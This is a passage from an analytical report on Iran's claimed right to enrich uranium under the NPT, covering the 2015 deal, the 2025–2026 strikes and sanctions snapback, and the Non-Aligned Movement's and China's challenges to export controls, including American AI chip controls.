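The record also partly supports Iran's complaint that its referral to the Council was political. The Board knew about the main breaches in November 2003 but did not find non-compliance until September 2005, about six weeks after Iran restarted work at Esfahan. It never made such a finding against South Korea or Egypt. Zarif said the "sole reason" for the pressure was Iran's refusal to give up the fuel cycle, and the timing suggests this refusal at least triggered it. The British ambassador told the Council that his government would suspend further action there if Iran suspended enrichment.

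That does not make the order invalid. Iran had committed breaches, and the IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, so the Board departed from the Statute more by waiting than by reporting. The Council also did not need the Board's permission, because Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any member bring to the Council's attention a situation that might endanger peace.

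Spies argues that the Council imposed on Iran the European demand that it suspend enrichment before negotiations. France and Britain, which had been negotiating with Iran, sponsored the resolutions and voted for them. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement and lets the Council only make recommendations. The rule does not apply to Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace. France and Britain should therefore have abstained unless the Council was responding to such a threat, and it never said that one existed.

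The Council had the power to order Iran to suspend enrichment, and the order very probably bound Iran. But the order did little to stop the centrifuges. Iran was running a single experimental chain of 164 centrifuges in the spring of 2006 and had about 19,000 installed by late 2013.

### How the 2015 deal avoided the question

In November 2013 Iran and the six powers reached an interim agreement in Geneva, under which a final deal would include a "mutually defined" enrichment programme. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, said the document did not recognise a right to enrich, while Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said it did.

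The final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), followed on 14 July 2015. The parties agreed on how much Iran could enrich without settling whether it had a right to enrich.

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 first-generation machines, at Natanz | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg, weighed as uranium hexafluoride gas | 15 years |
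| Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Reprocessing | None | 15 years |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge production | Continuous surveillance | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium concentrate | Continuous surveillance | 25 years |

Iran also agreed to apply the additional protocol, to rebuild the Arak reactor so that it would produce much less plutonium, and to refrain, with no end date, from specified work useful for designing a nuclear explosive.

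The American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year, up from an estimated two or three months, and the limits were roughly consistent with that aim. Making one weapon's worth of 90 per cent material (25 kg of uranium-235) from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units. A first-generation Iranian centrifuge performs about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them would need about 14 months. The permitted stock contained only about 7 kg of uranium-235, and using it would shorten that time to just under 12 months. The calculation assumes that Iran would not reinstall the centrifuges it had put into storage.

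On 20 July 2015 the Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. It ended its earlier resolutions, including the order to suspend, on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. The Council did not say that the old order had been unlawful, or that Iran had ever complied with it. It had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, but it only urged full implementation of the plan containing the new limits, whose measures the parties called voluntary. Iran had also called its 2003 suspension voluntary.

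The JCPOA's wording on rights was equally careful. Carrying out the deal would enable Iran to "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the NPT, but the parties did not name enrichment as part of that right, although much of the text concerns Iran's enrichment programme. Other states would eventually treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state. Iran could take these terms as acceptance of its position, while Washington could say it had agreed only to a limited programme.

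The Council decided that the deal's terms set no precedent for any other state or for rights and obligations under the NPT. Iran stated that it had not accepted the validity of the earlier sanctions. The Council also kept a procedure for restoring the old resolutions, including the order to suspend enrichment, if Iran seriously breached the deal.

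## What has become of Iran's claim since the 2015 deal broke down?

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. It waited a year and then did so in steps. During 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stock and enrichment level, and resumed enriching at Fordow. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol. That April it began enriching to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

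In a June 2026 statement reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that the NPT sets no numerical ceiling on enrichment and that the legal test is whether a state has diverted material to military purposes. He is right that the treaty sets no ceiling; the cap on Iran's enrichment came from the 2015 deal. Iran also enriched uranium to 60 per cent in declared plants, where inspectors could measure the product.

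Yeaw replied for the United States at the review conference that no civilian purpose explains the stockpile. Iran said in 2021 that it wanted the material to make molybdenum-99, a source of medical isotopes. Isotope producers worldwide once used a total of about 40 to 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, which contained enough uranium-235 to supply them all for roughly six years at that rate. The medical explanation is hard to believe for a stock of that size.

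### The finding and the first strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board resolved, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over sites that it had never declared amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Inspectors had found uranium traces at the sites and had spent years asking where they came from. The Board did not base its finding on the uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

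Much of the suspected work dated from the early 2000s, so Iran could fairly call it old, but its refusal to explain the traces was recent. Najafi's point that nobody has shown Iran diverting a gram does not answer the finding either, because it concerns declared material and the traces came from undeclared material.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States struck three facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later. The damaged sites that held nuclear material included Fordow and two enrichment plants at Natanz, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of the month for their safety.

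On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that nothing allows a state to suspend its safeguards agreement, according to his report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. On 9 September 2025 he and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, but Iran never put them into practice.

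### The Security Council's order returns

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had meanwhile notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was in serious breach of the deal. This started the procedure in resolution 2231 for restoring the old UN sanctions. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

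Once they had given notice, the Council had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, or the earlier resolutions would return. Permanent members could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, but only four of the fifteen members voted for it. The earlier resolutions, including the order to suspend all enrichment, came back into effect on 28 September.

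Iran, Russia and China say this was unlawful. They argue that the Europeans lost the right to use the procedure by failing to deliver the trade the deal promised, and that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 anyway. The complaint about trade has some moral force, but the resolution required only that a participant in the deal give notice of what it believed to be a serious breach. The three European states were still participants, unlike the United States, which had already left the deal when it tried the same procedure in 2020. Nearly all the Council's members rejected that attempt.

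If the Security Council's order is back in force, Iran has a duty not to enrich, regardless of what Article IV protects. The IAEA's Board has treated the order as in force. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that in November 2025 the Board cited the resolutions from 1696 onwards and asked Grossi to report on them. Iran responded by formally ending the Cairo agreement.

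Iranian officials said at the time that damage to Natanz and Fordow had stopped the country's enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran may therefore be doing what the order requires while denying that the order exists. The IAEA told member states in June 2026 that it did not know whether Iran had suspended enrichment, according to an Associated Press report carried by All Israel News.

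### A second war and no inspectors

Grossi warned Iran in January 2026 that without information and access he could not conclude that its declared material remained in peaceful use. Washington and Tehran were negotiating over enrichment again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the two countries hit nuclear sites again during the war, according to the London-based Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

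The two governments reached a memorandum in Islamabad on 17 June. Under it, Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and both sides would discuss "the issue of enrichment", according to a Security Council briefing by the UN's political department (UN DPPA). That wording does not recognise a right to enrich. By mid-August the interim deal was close to expiring, and by the autumn they were exchanging fire again.

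On 9 September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia and China can veto any new measures.

According to Grossi's November report, Iran has told the IAEA nothing about its declared nuclear material and facilities except the Bushehr power plant, which inspectors visited from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls this the only visit since June 2025. It probably should have said since the second war began, because Grossi told the Board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned and checked many undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025).

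Iran announced a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the June 2025 war, and inspectors have never seen it. In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that Iran had not even told the IAEA the plant's precise location (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). In November Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's conditions.

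### Iran's case and the replies

Iran's ambassador Gholamhossein Darzi restated the claim to the General Assembly in October 2026, in a speech reported by the Iranian agency Mehr News. He said that Article IV guarantees the full fuel cycle and that no state "can unilaterally rewrite the Treaty". He denied that Iran had abandoned or formally suspended its safeguards obligations, and blamed the attackers for making inspections unsafe.

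Gharibabadi's argument about safety is his strongest, since the IAEA withdrew its own staff for the same reason. But danger to inspectors does not explain why Iran has sent no accounts of its uranium, which it could do without admitting anyone. Iran could reply that reporting the stockpile's location would show its enemies where to strike. That fear is reasonable after two bombing campaigns, but it does not release Iran from the agreement. Without the accounts, Gharibabadi's own test of non-diversion is impossible to apply.

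Darzi also complained that neither the Security Council nor the IAEA's leadership had formally condemned the strikes. The Council strongly condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but this time a member with a veto took part in the attacks. Grossi has said that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, but he stated this as a general rule.

Russia's envoy to the IAEA, Mikhail Ulyanov, dismissed an American call for Iran to give up its nuclear programme and said Iran had an "inalienable right" to pursue it, according to Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026). China and Russia said in a joint statement in Beijing in March 2025 that others should respect Iran's right to the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Both governments have since voted for Iran's position, but their support did not prevent the return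 of sanctions or either war.

Germany has demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, answered that the right "is not something Germany, France or others have granted us", according to *Iran rejects demand to halt uranium enrichment, criticizes IAEA for ‘nontechnical speculation’* in The Times of Israel. His answer fits the savings clause in Article IV.

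At a forum in Doha on 5 December, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that under the NPT countries "have the right to enrich for civilian purposes up to 3.75%", as quoted from the *Guardian* in The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*. This appeared to support Iran's claim, and Iranian state media reported it under the headline *UN chief recognizes Iran's right to enrich uranium under NPT* (Press TV, 2026). But the treaty contains no such figure, and Guterres was probably thinking of the 3.67 per cent cap in the 2015 deal.

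Four days earlier he had described limited enrichment as a possible compromise in exchange for free navigation, according to The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026). He was proposing peace terms, and his office has no authority to interpret the NPT. Even on his reading of it, the treaty would not protect enrichment to 60 per cent.

### The 2026 review conference

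Iran and the United States had put these arguments to the other NPT parties at the conference that opened on 27 April 2026. Hardly any of the parties disputed a general right to peaceful nuclear energy, but they disagreed over enrichment, over how far the right depends on inspection, and over the attacks. The conference adopted no final document, so it endorsed neither Iran's reading of Article IV nor the American one and reached no agreement on strikes against plants under safeguards.

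The parties to the treaty are left with the rather weak wording of the principles they adopted in 1995. They said then that attacks on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" endanger nuclear safety and "raise serious concerns" about the law on the use of force. This wording does not ban such attacks, and an attacker can argue that its target was not peaceful.

The problem spread beyond Iran during the conference. Grossi told the Board that a drone strike on 17 May damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and that the plant had to run emergency diesel generators (IAEA, 2026).

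### The bill to leave the treaty

Members of Iran's parliament introduced a bill to withdraw from the NPT in March 2026, and in September parliament began considering a version under its fastest procedure. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said in November that deputies had drafted and registered the texts and would pass them as soon as the leadership decided to leave, according to the Russian agency TASS and the Bulgarian site Vesti. By his account, parliament will not make the decision. Araghchi said in Doha that the treaty had failed to protect Iran and that the attacks had caused the debate. He had said in November that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now", according to JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*.

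Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe those events. Iran could cite two bombing campaigns against its nuclear sites. Passing a bill would not start the three months, which run only from the government's notice. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and the other parties have never settled whether it is still a member.

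Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would end both Iran's promise not to make nuclear weapons and its safeguards agreement, which lasts only while Iran is a party to the treaty. Iran would keep whatever freedom to enrich uranium it had before joining, but would lose its claim under Article IV to the exchange of nuclear technology. Russia could not lawfully keep supplying fuel to Bushehr unless new safeguards covered it, because Article III requires safeguards on exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. Iran would remain responsible for earlier breaches, as the Security Council affirmed in resolution 1887, and would still be bound by the Council's order to suspend enrichment, which rests on the UN Charter.

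### Whether the claim protected the programme

Article IV did not prevent Israel or the United States from bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. Israel has never joined the NPT, so it has no obligations to Iran under the treaty. The United States is a party, but the legal case against its attacks rests mainly on the UN Charter.

The 2015 deal protected the programme for a while. Between January 2016 and May 2018 Iran enriched uranium openly, under limits and close inspection, without UN nuclear sanctions. Iranians who want to leave the NPT can point out that the United States ended this arrangement while Iran was complying, so accepting limits was no guarantee. Their opponents can point out that the attacks came only after Iran had built up its 60 per cent stock and the IAEA Board had found it in non-compliance. Nobody can know whether Iran would have escaped attack if it had stayed within the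 limits.

Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have the same right under Article IV as Iran. Nobody threatens their enrichment plants, mainly because they are on far better terms with Washington than Iran is and inspectors can account for their nuclear material. Brazil also admits inspectors from Argentina, its former nuclear rival, through an agency the two countries run together.

Iran's claim has been more useful in negotiations. The Islamabad memorandum kept enrichment open for discussion after the strikes had wrecked the plants, and Trump had said in May that Iran could enrich after a moratorium. But the claim has also made compromise harder, because a government that calls enrichment non-negotiable cannot easily agree to even a temporary halt. Iranian officials say that damage to the plants has already stopped enrichment.

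## Why do non-aligned states defend access to technology, and have controls denied it?

Iran has found its broadest support for its claimed right to enrich uranium in the Non-Aligned Movement. Apart from Iran, the only members with active enrichment programmes are India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons. The other members have defended the right for two decades, although they do not use it. They also complain that suppliers' export controls deny them technology that the NPT promised.

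### What the Movement asks for

The Non-Aligned Movement treats the NPT as a complete list of the limits that its parties accepted. In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy*, the Movement (2019) argued that the treaty bans no peaceful transfer because of a technology's "sensitivity" and requires only safeguards. On that view, a supplier that refuses to sell centrifuges to an inspected country because they are dangerous is applying a rule that the treaty does not contain. The Movement wants all states to negotiate any new controls, and it wants the existing supplier groups to let every state join.

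At the 2026 review conference, Indonesia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement's NPT members and claimed a sovereign right to "develop the full national fuel cycle" (Non-Aligned Movement, *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). It also said that blocking transfers on the pretext of an interpretation of the treaty conflicts with the treaty's purpose. The claimed right goes further than the wording Pandey quotes, which ties each state's fuel-cycle policy to its treaty obligations. The Movement's 2019 paper contains both versions, so cautious members and Iran can each cite it to support their position.

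The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025) argued that inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement already give suppliers the assurance they need, so suppliers should lift all restrictions on states with such agreements. It added that voluntary steps must not become legal obligations, a point that applies most obviously to the additional protocol.

The Movement objects to export controls on countries that have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, but not to export controls as such. Its 2019 paper calls for a total ban on nuclear supply to states outside the NPT, and for full safeguards as a precondition of any new supply to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

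Some of its demands go well beyond the treaty. The same paper calls on developed states to extend assistance "as requested" and to give non-nuclear-weapon states preferential treatment, whereas Article IV requires only "due consideration" of developing areas' needs. The South African Presidency has urged the Movement to reaffirm an "inalienable right of access" to nuclear materials, equipment and technology. Mexico suggested a right of access in 1968, but the treaty's final text left it out.

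### Why states without centrifuges backed Iran

The Non-Aligned Movement took up Iran's case early, sending ministers from its three-country leadership to Tehran in November 2005, two months after the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Movement recalled the visit in a later joint statement with Iran's foreign minister. In September 2006 its leaders met in Havana and declared that states' fuel-cycle policies "must be respected" (Non-Aligned Movement, 2006), whereas the NPT review conferences had only ever agreed that they "should" be. The leaders also welcomed Iran's cooperation with the IAEA and warned against "undue pressure or interference" in the agency's work, according to Oneindia (2006).

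Governments rarely explain why they sign summit declarations. Cuba's foreign minister, Felipe Pérez Roque, came closest in Havana when he said that members "reject any monopoly over nuclear technology", quoted in RFE/RL's *Iran Wins Backing From Nonaligned Bloc* (2006). The remark makes most sense in light of President Bush's 2004 plan to keep uranium enrichment from countries that did not already do it. Even a government with no plans to enrich had a reason to object, since the plan would have permanently removed that option and given it nothing it could not already buy. It also gave up very little by supporting Iran.

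Members also had older grievances. At the 1995 review conference, Tanzania's delegate complained that only states without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections. The Movement's 2025 safeguards paper asked the nuclear-weapon states to accept full inspections too. Some prominent members, including Cuba and Zimbabwe, were under American sanctions and had little reason to accept that the United States should decide which countries could be trusted.

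Non-aligned states that supported the right did not always support Iran. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Letter dated 21 December 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (2006) conveyed the Havana statement to the Security Council. Two days later the Council unanimously imposed its first sanctions on Iran. Congo, Ghana, Peru, Qatar and Tanzania, all members of the Movement, voted for them.

### How the suppliers' rules grew

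Article III requires safeguards on nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, but the drafters did not list the equipment it covers. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), fifteen supplier states therefore met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. The Zangger Committee's "trigger list" names the goods whose export requires safeguards.

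In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1977. France had meanwhile agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil enrichment technology. The guidelines called for restraint in such sales, and neither French sale was completed.

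The group tightened its rules in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, and again in 2011.

| Year | Rule | Is it in the NPT? | The Movement's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Safeguards must cover exported nuclear material and the material that listed equipment handles | Yes, in Article III | Accepts it |
| 1977 | Suppliers should show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology | No | Rejects limits based on "sensitivity" |
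| 1992 | A buyer of trigger-list goods must have safeguards on all its nuclear material | Parties must accept such safeguards, but the treaty does not make them a condition of sale | Supports it |
| 1992 | Suppliers also control "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses | No | Objects to "undue restrictions" on peaceful trade |
| 2011 | A buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must have an additional protocol, or belong to an approved regional inspection system | No | Objects to turning voluntary steps into obligations |

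The regional alternative in the 2011 rule suits Argentina and Brazil, which have their joint inspection agency but no additional protocols.

Article III leaves each supplier free to decide whether to sell, so it does not forbid stricter rules. The Movement's better argument is that a supplier who keeps adding conditions is hardly facilitating "the fullest possible exchange". But its claim that a comprehensive safeguards agreement gives suppliers enough assurance had already proved badly wrong in Iraq, which had such an agreement throughout its secret nuclear programme.

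The complaint about who writes the rules is harder to answer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, which decide by consensus, and critics call it a cartel. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, reply that the guidelines are not binding and that each government decides on its own licences. They also doubt that a UN-wide body could keep the technical lists up to date. Even if they are right, countries outside the group still have to meet conditions they had no part in setting. In 2010 the NPT parties encouraged one another to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" in their export controls. Suppliers take this as an endorsement of their group, though the parties did not name it.

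The Nuclear Suppliers Group's treatment of India gives the Non-Aligned Movement its best evidence of discrimination. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule requiring safeguards on all nuclear material, although India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT, and had prompted the group's creation with its 1974 nuclear test. An NPT party could fairly ask what it had gained by renouncing nuclear weapons. The grievance is awkward for the Movement, though, because India is one of its founding members.

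### Offers of assured fuel

Suppliers have tried to make enrichment unnecessary for newcomers by guaranteeing their fuel. Goodman recalls that some governments suspected Bush's 2004 offer was a scheme to deprive them of their right to the technology. They were correct about its plain terms, since the offer required states to renounce the technology in exchange for guaranteed fuel.

Later schemes to guarantee fuel supplies did not require states to give up enrichment. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve of low-enriched uranium under the agency's control. The Board of Governors approved the plan in December 2010, and the fuel bank, in Kazakhstan, received its uranium in 2019. A state can buy from it at market prices if its normal supply fails for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. The bank holds about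 90 tonnes, roughly one full load for a large power reactor.

The Movement remained wary. In 2019 it insisted that all IAEA members should decide on such schemes by consensus, and that no scheme should prejudice a state's right to its own fuel cycle. Indonesia was still calling for "caution" on fuel guarantees in 2026. The worry seems to be that countries will gradually be expected to use an optional service, and that a country building its own plant will have to explain why it did not use the bank. Indonesia had the same fear about small modular reactors, a new type of compact power plant, and warned that they must not create "implicit expectations or new benchmarks" for developing countries.

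Eligibility is a more practical problem. A buyer needs a clean safeguards record, so Iran could not have used the bank while the IAEA Board was considering its case. Suppliers would call that a sensible precaution, but to a government that regards such cases as political, the guarantee fails just when a political dispute cuts off its fuel. The bank is useful to countries with one or two reactors and reasonable relations with the agency, including many of the Movement's members that plan to use nuclear power.

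### The same clause in two other treaties

The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) copied Article IV's second paragraph almost word for word. Under Article X, parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents. The drafters left out the NPT's phrase "inalienable right". The convention has no inspectorate, so a company exporting fermentation tanks cannot rely on an international agency to check how the buyer uses them. Export controls therefore matter more than they do for nuclear technology, and the clause gives developing countries less leverage. Maletta and colleagues attribute some of the recent bitterness over these obligations to disputes about sharing vaccine technology during the Covid-19 pandemic.

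The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) comes much closer than the NPT to what the Movement wants. Article XI expressly gives parties the right to develop, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals for permitted purposes. It also forbids them to maintain restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and would impede peaceful trade. The NPT has no such ban. But the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports, continued its work after the convention took effect in 1997. Its members argue that their controls are compatible with the convention because they help to prevent chemical weapons, so states still disagree about which restrictions are "incompatible".

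The chemical treaty also grades chemicals by danger. A party may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, and only for research, medicine or protection. The Movement says the NPT makes no such distinction by "sensitivity", and the comparison supports the Movement's reading because it shows how negotiators write such a limit when they agree on one. China has since combined the three treaties' cooperation clauses in its General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses.

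### Whether the controls denied access

Goodman sees "little empirical evidence" that export controls have infringed developing countries' rights. His main figure is the IAEA's spending on assistance, which rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. He calculates that this is about 50 per cent more than rising prices, population and IAEA membership explain. American prices rose about ninefold over the period, so real spending grew roughly sevenfold. The 2024 total comes to about $1 million for each of some 150 recipient countries.

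The money pays for things like cancer treatment, crop breeding and insect control. This spending is good evidence that the treaty's supporters did not abandon the promise of cooperation, but it does not show whether a state could buy centrifuges or a specialised machine tool. The Movement still complains that approved IAEA projects go without funding.

Licence refusals bear more directly on the question, but the data are poor. In 2022 the Nuclear Suppliers Group stated that few NPT parties had been refused listed goods and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Nobody outside the group can check this, because it does not publish figures. The European Union does publish some, and Maletta and colleagues report that its members refused 813 licences for dual-use goods of all kinds in 2022, worth about €1 billion, or 0.04 per cent of the Union's exports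 of goods. The percentage is small partly because the total includes all goods, not just dual-use ones. The Union does not say how many refusals concerned nuclear goods. No count of refusals includes sales for which the seller never applied for a licence because they expected a refusal.

According to Maletta and colleagues, studies of why some countries succeed in building nuclear power and others do not mostly point to domestic politics, economics and nuclear accidents, and do not highlight export controls. That explanation is fairly convincing for power reactors, which suppliers compete to sell, but it cannot be extended to enrichment, where suppliers set out to restrict sales. Trade data show that countries with export controls take part in more high-technology trade, but the controls may not have caused the trade, because countries that already trade in advanced goods have more reason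 to adopt controls.

Developing countries have given mixed testimony on whether controls denied them technology. At the 1995 review conference, Iran tried to get the parties to reject the supplier groups, but only a few non-aligned states backed it, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). Malaysia's delegate said that his country had not experienced discrimination, though he wanted a forum for complaints, and Indonesia was satisfied with nuclear cooperation so far. Australia and Britain argued that cost, infrastructure and cheaper sources of energy held countries back more than controls did. Both were suppliers, but Malaysia and Indonesia had no obvious reason to defend suppliers.

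American pressure kept Iran from openly buying enrichment technology but did not deprive it of nuclear power. In 1995, days before the committee on peaceful uses finished its work, President Clinton attacked Russia's plan to sell Iran a reactor and called for a trade embargo. Acting on direct instructions from Tehran, Iran's delegate then insisted on adding a paragraph against unilateral restrictions, but the other non-aligned states did not support him. Iran had a real grievance, since the IAEA had not yet found any breach by Iran, though inspectors later learned that it had been hiding imported uranium since 1991. In May 1995, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed to drop a centrifuge plant from the deal, but Russia went on to complete the reactor at Bushehr.

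Sanctions probably hinder the few countries under them more than export controls do. An export control applies to listed goods, and a supplier can still license the sale. Broad sanctions also affect banks, shipping and insurance, so a hospital that is allowed to import a medical isotope may find no bank willing to handle the payment. Cuba and Iran have used the UN debates on peaceful uses to complain about American and European sanctions. Goodman notes that such complaints usually concern the sanctions' economic and humanitarian effects, not the limits on nuclear cooperation.

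## How has China extended the peaceful-uses claim to AI?

China drafted the General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses, which governments such as Cuba and Iran have used to attack sanctions. Article IV promises the exchange of nuclear technology among the treaty's parties, and China has extended that promise to all states and most advanced technologies. Since 2023 it has also spoken of equal rights to develop AI. Both claims are aimed mainly at American controls on advanced chips.

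### The "peaceful uses" resolutions

In October 2021 China submitted a draft resolution called *Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security* to the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The Assembly adopted it that year and passed revised versions in 2022 and 2024. Each time it reaffirmed that efforts to stop the spread of weapons should not hamper peaceful cooperation in science and technology. It also noted with concern that export controls were creating "undue" restrictions.

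The principle comes from the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but China claims more than they provide. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) says in *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* that "all States" have an "inalienable right" to take part as fully as they can in exchanges of technical information, materials and equipment. Like Iran's ambassador Iravani, the ministry applies the word "inalienable" to the exchange of technology, which the NPT does not do.

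The phrase "All States" also departs from Article IV, which refers to the parties to the treaty, who have taken on obligations in return. The ministry wants access for peaceful purposes in fields from nuclear technology, biology and chemistry to electronics, communications and aerospace. No treaty like the NPT covers electronics, so a state that claims chips under this formula has made no verifiable promise about how it will use them.

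The ministry responds that peaceful use is "not a byproduct of fulfilling the non-proliferation obligations" but something states need to realise their right to development. If the right comes from development, the claim does not depend on a treaty bargain, but it also loses much of Article IV's persuasive force, which comes from what the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up.

The ministry also concedes in the working paper that states may control dual-use goods "as necessary" for their security, and says the resolution has never denied this. Its complaint is therefore limited to "undue" controls, a term it does not define. All four of the main supplier groups say that they do not mean to obstruct legitimate civil trade or cooperation, so China reasonably asks them to explain why particular controls are necessary.

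Votes for the resolution rose from 78 in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024. In a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office (2025) says that the Assembly adopted the 2022 and 2024 versions by an "overwhelming majority". Of the UN's 193 members, fewer than half voted for the 2022 version and about 54 per cent voted for the 2024 one.

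Between those two votes China strengthened its complaint but softened its demands, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024). The 2022 text said undue restrictions "persist", while the 2024 text said they were "increasing" and included "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". But China dropped its demand that the supplier groups be open to participation by all states and asked only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". It also added "formulating guiding principles as appropriate" to the steps governments might take.

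The milder remedy may have helped to win over states that belong to the groups. Fifteen countries that had not supported the 2022 resolution voted for the next one, while four earlier supporters abstained or did not vote. Brazil, which had abstained in 2022, was the most significant convert. It had just chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group and knew the control system from the inside, so its vote is hard to explain as loyalty to Beijing alone. Argentina, a member of all the groups, went from abstaining to voting against. India and Mexico abstained.

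### The chip controls

In 2019 the United States put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export to China the most powerful AI chips, as well as equipment for making advanced chips there, and it has since tightened the rules several times. By the end of its 2026 financial year, the American chip designer Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market, according to the Greek report *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (InfoCom, 2026).

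China introduced the first resolution a year before the American chip controls of October 2022, so the controls cannot have prompted it, though the measures against Huawei may have. The controls are a more likely explanation for the harsher language of 2024. SIPRI reports that many states and commentators regard the resolutions as an attempt to discredit American controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers.

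The resolutions are poorly suited to that purpose, because they also criticise the supplier groups, while the United States adopted its October 2022 controls on its own. Opening the groups to every state would therefore not give China any more Nvidia chips. The four groups are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

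American officials give both military and competitive reasons for the controls. China's policy of "military–civil fusion" aims to let the armed forces benefit from civilian technology, so American officials treat any Chinese buyer as a possible route to the military. SIPRI notes that they have also spoken of using export controls to stay ahead in key technologies. A Chinese buyer could in principle address the military concern by proving that its use is peaceful, but that would not address the competitive concern, because a purely civilian AI company is still a rival.

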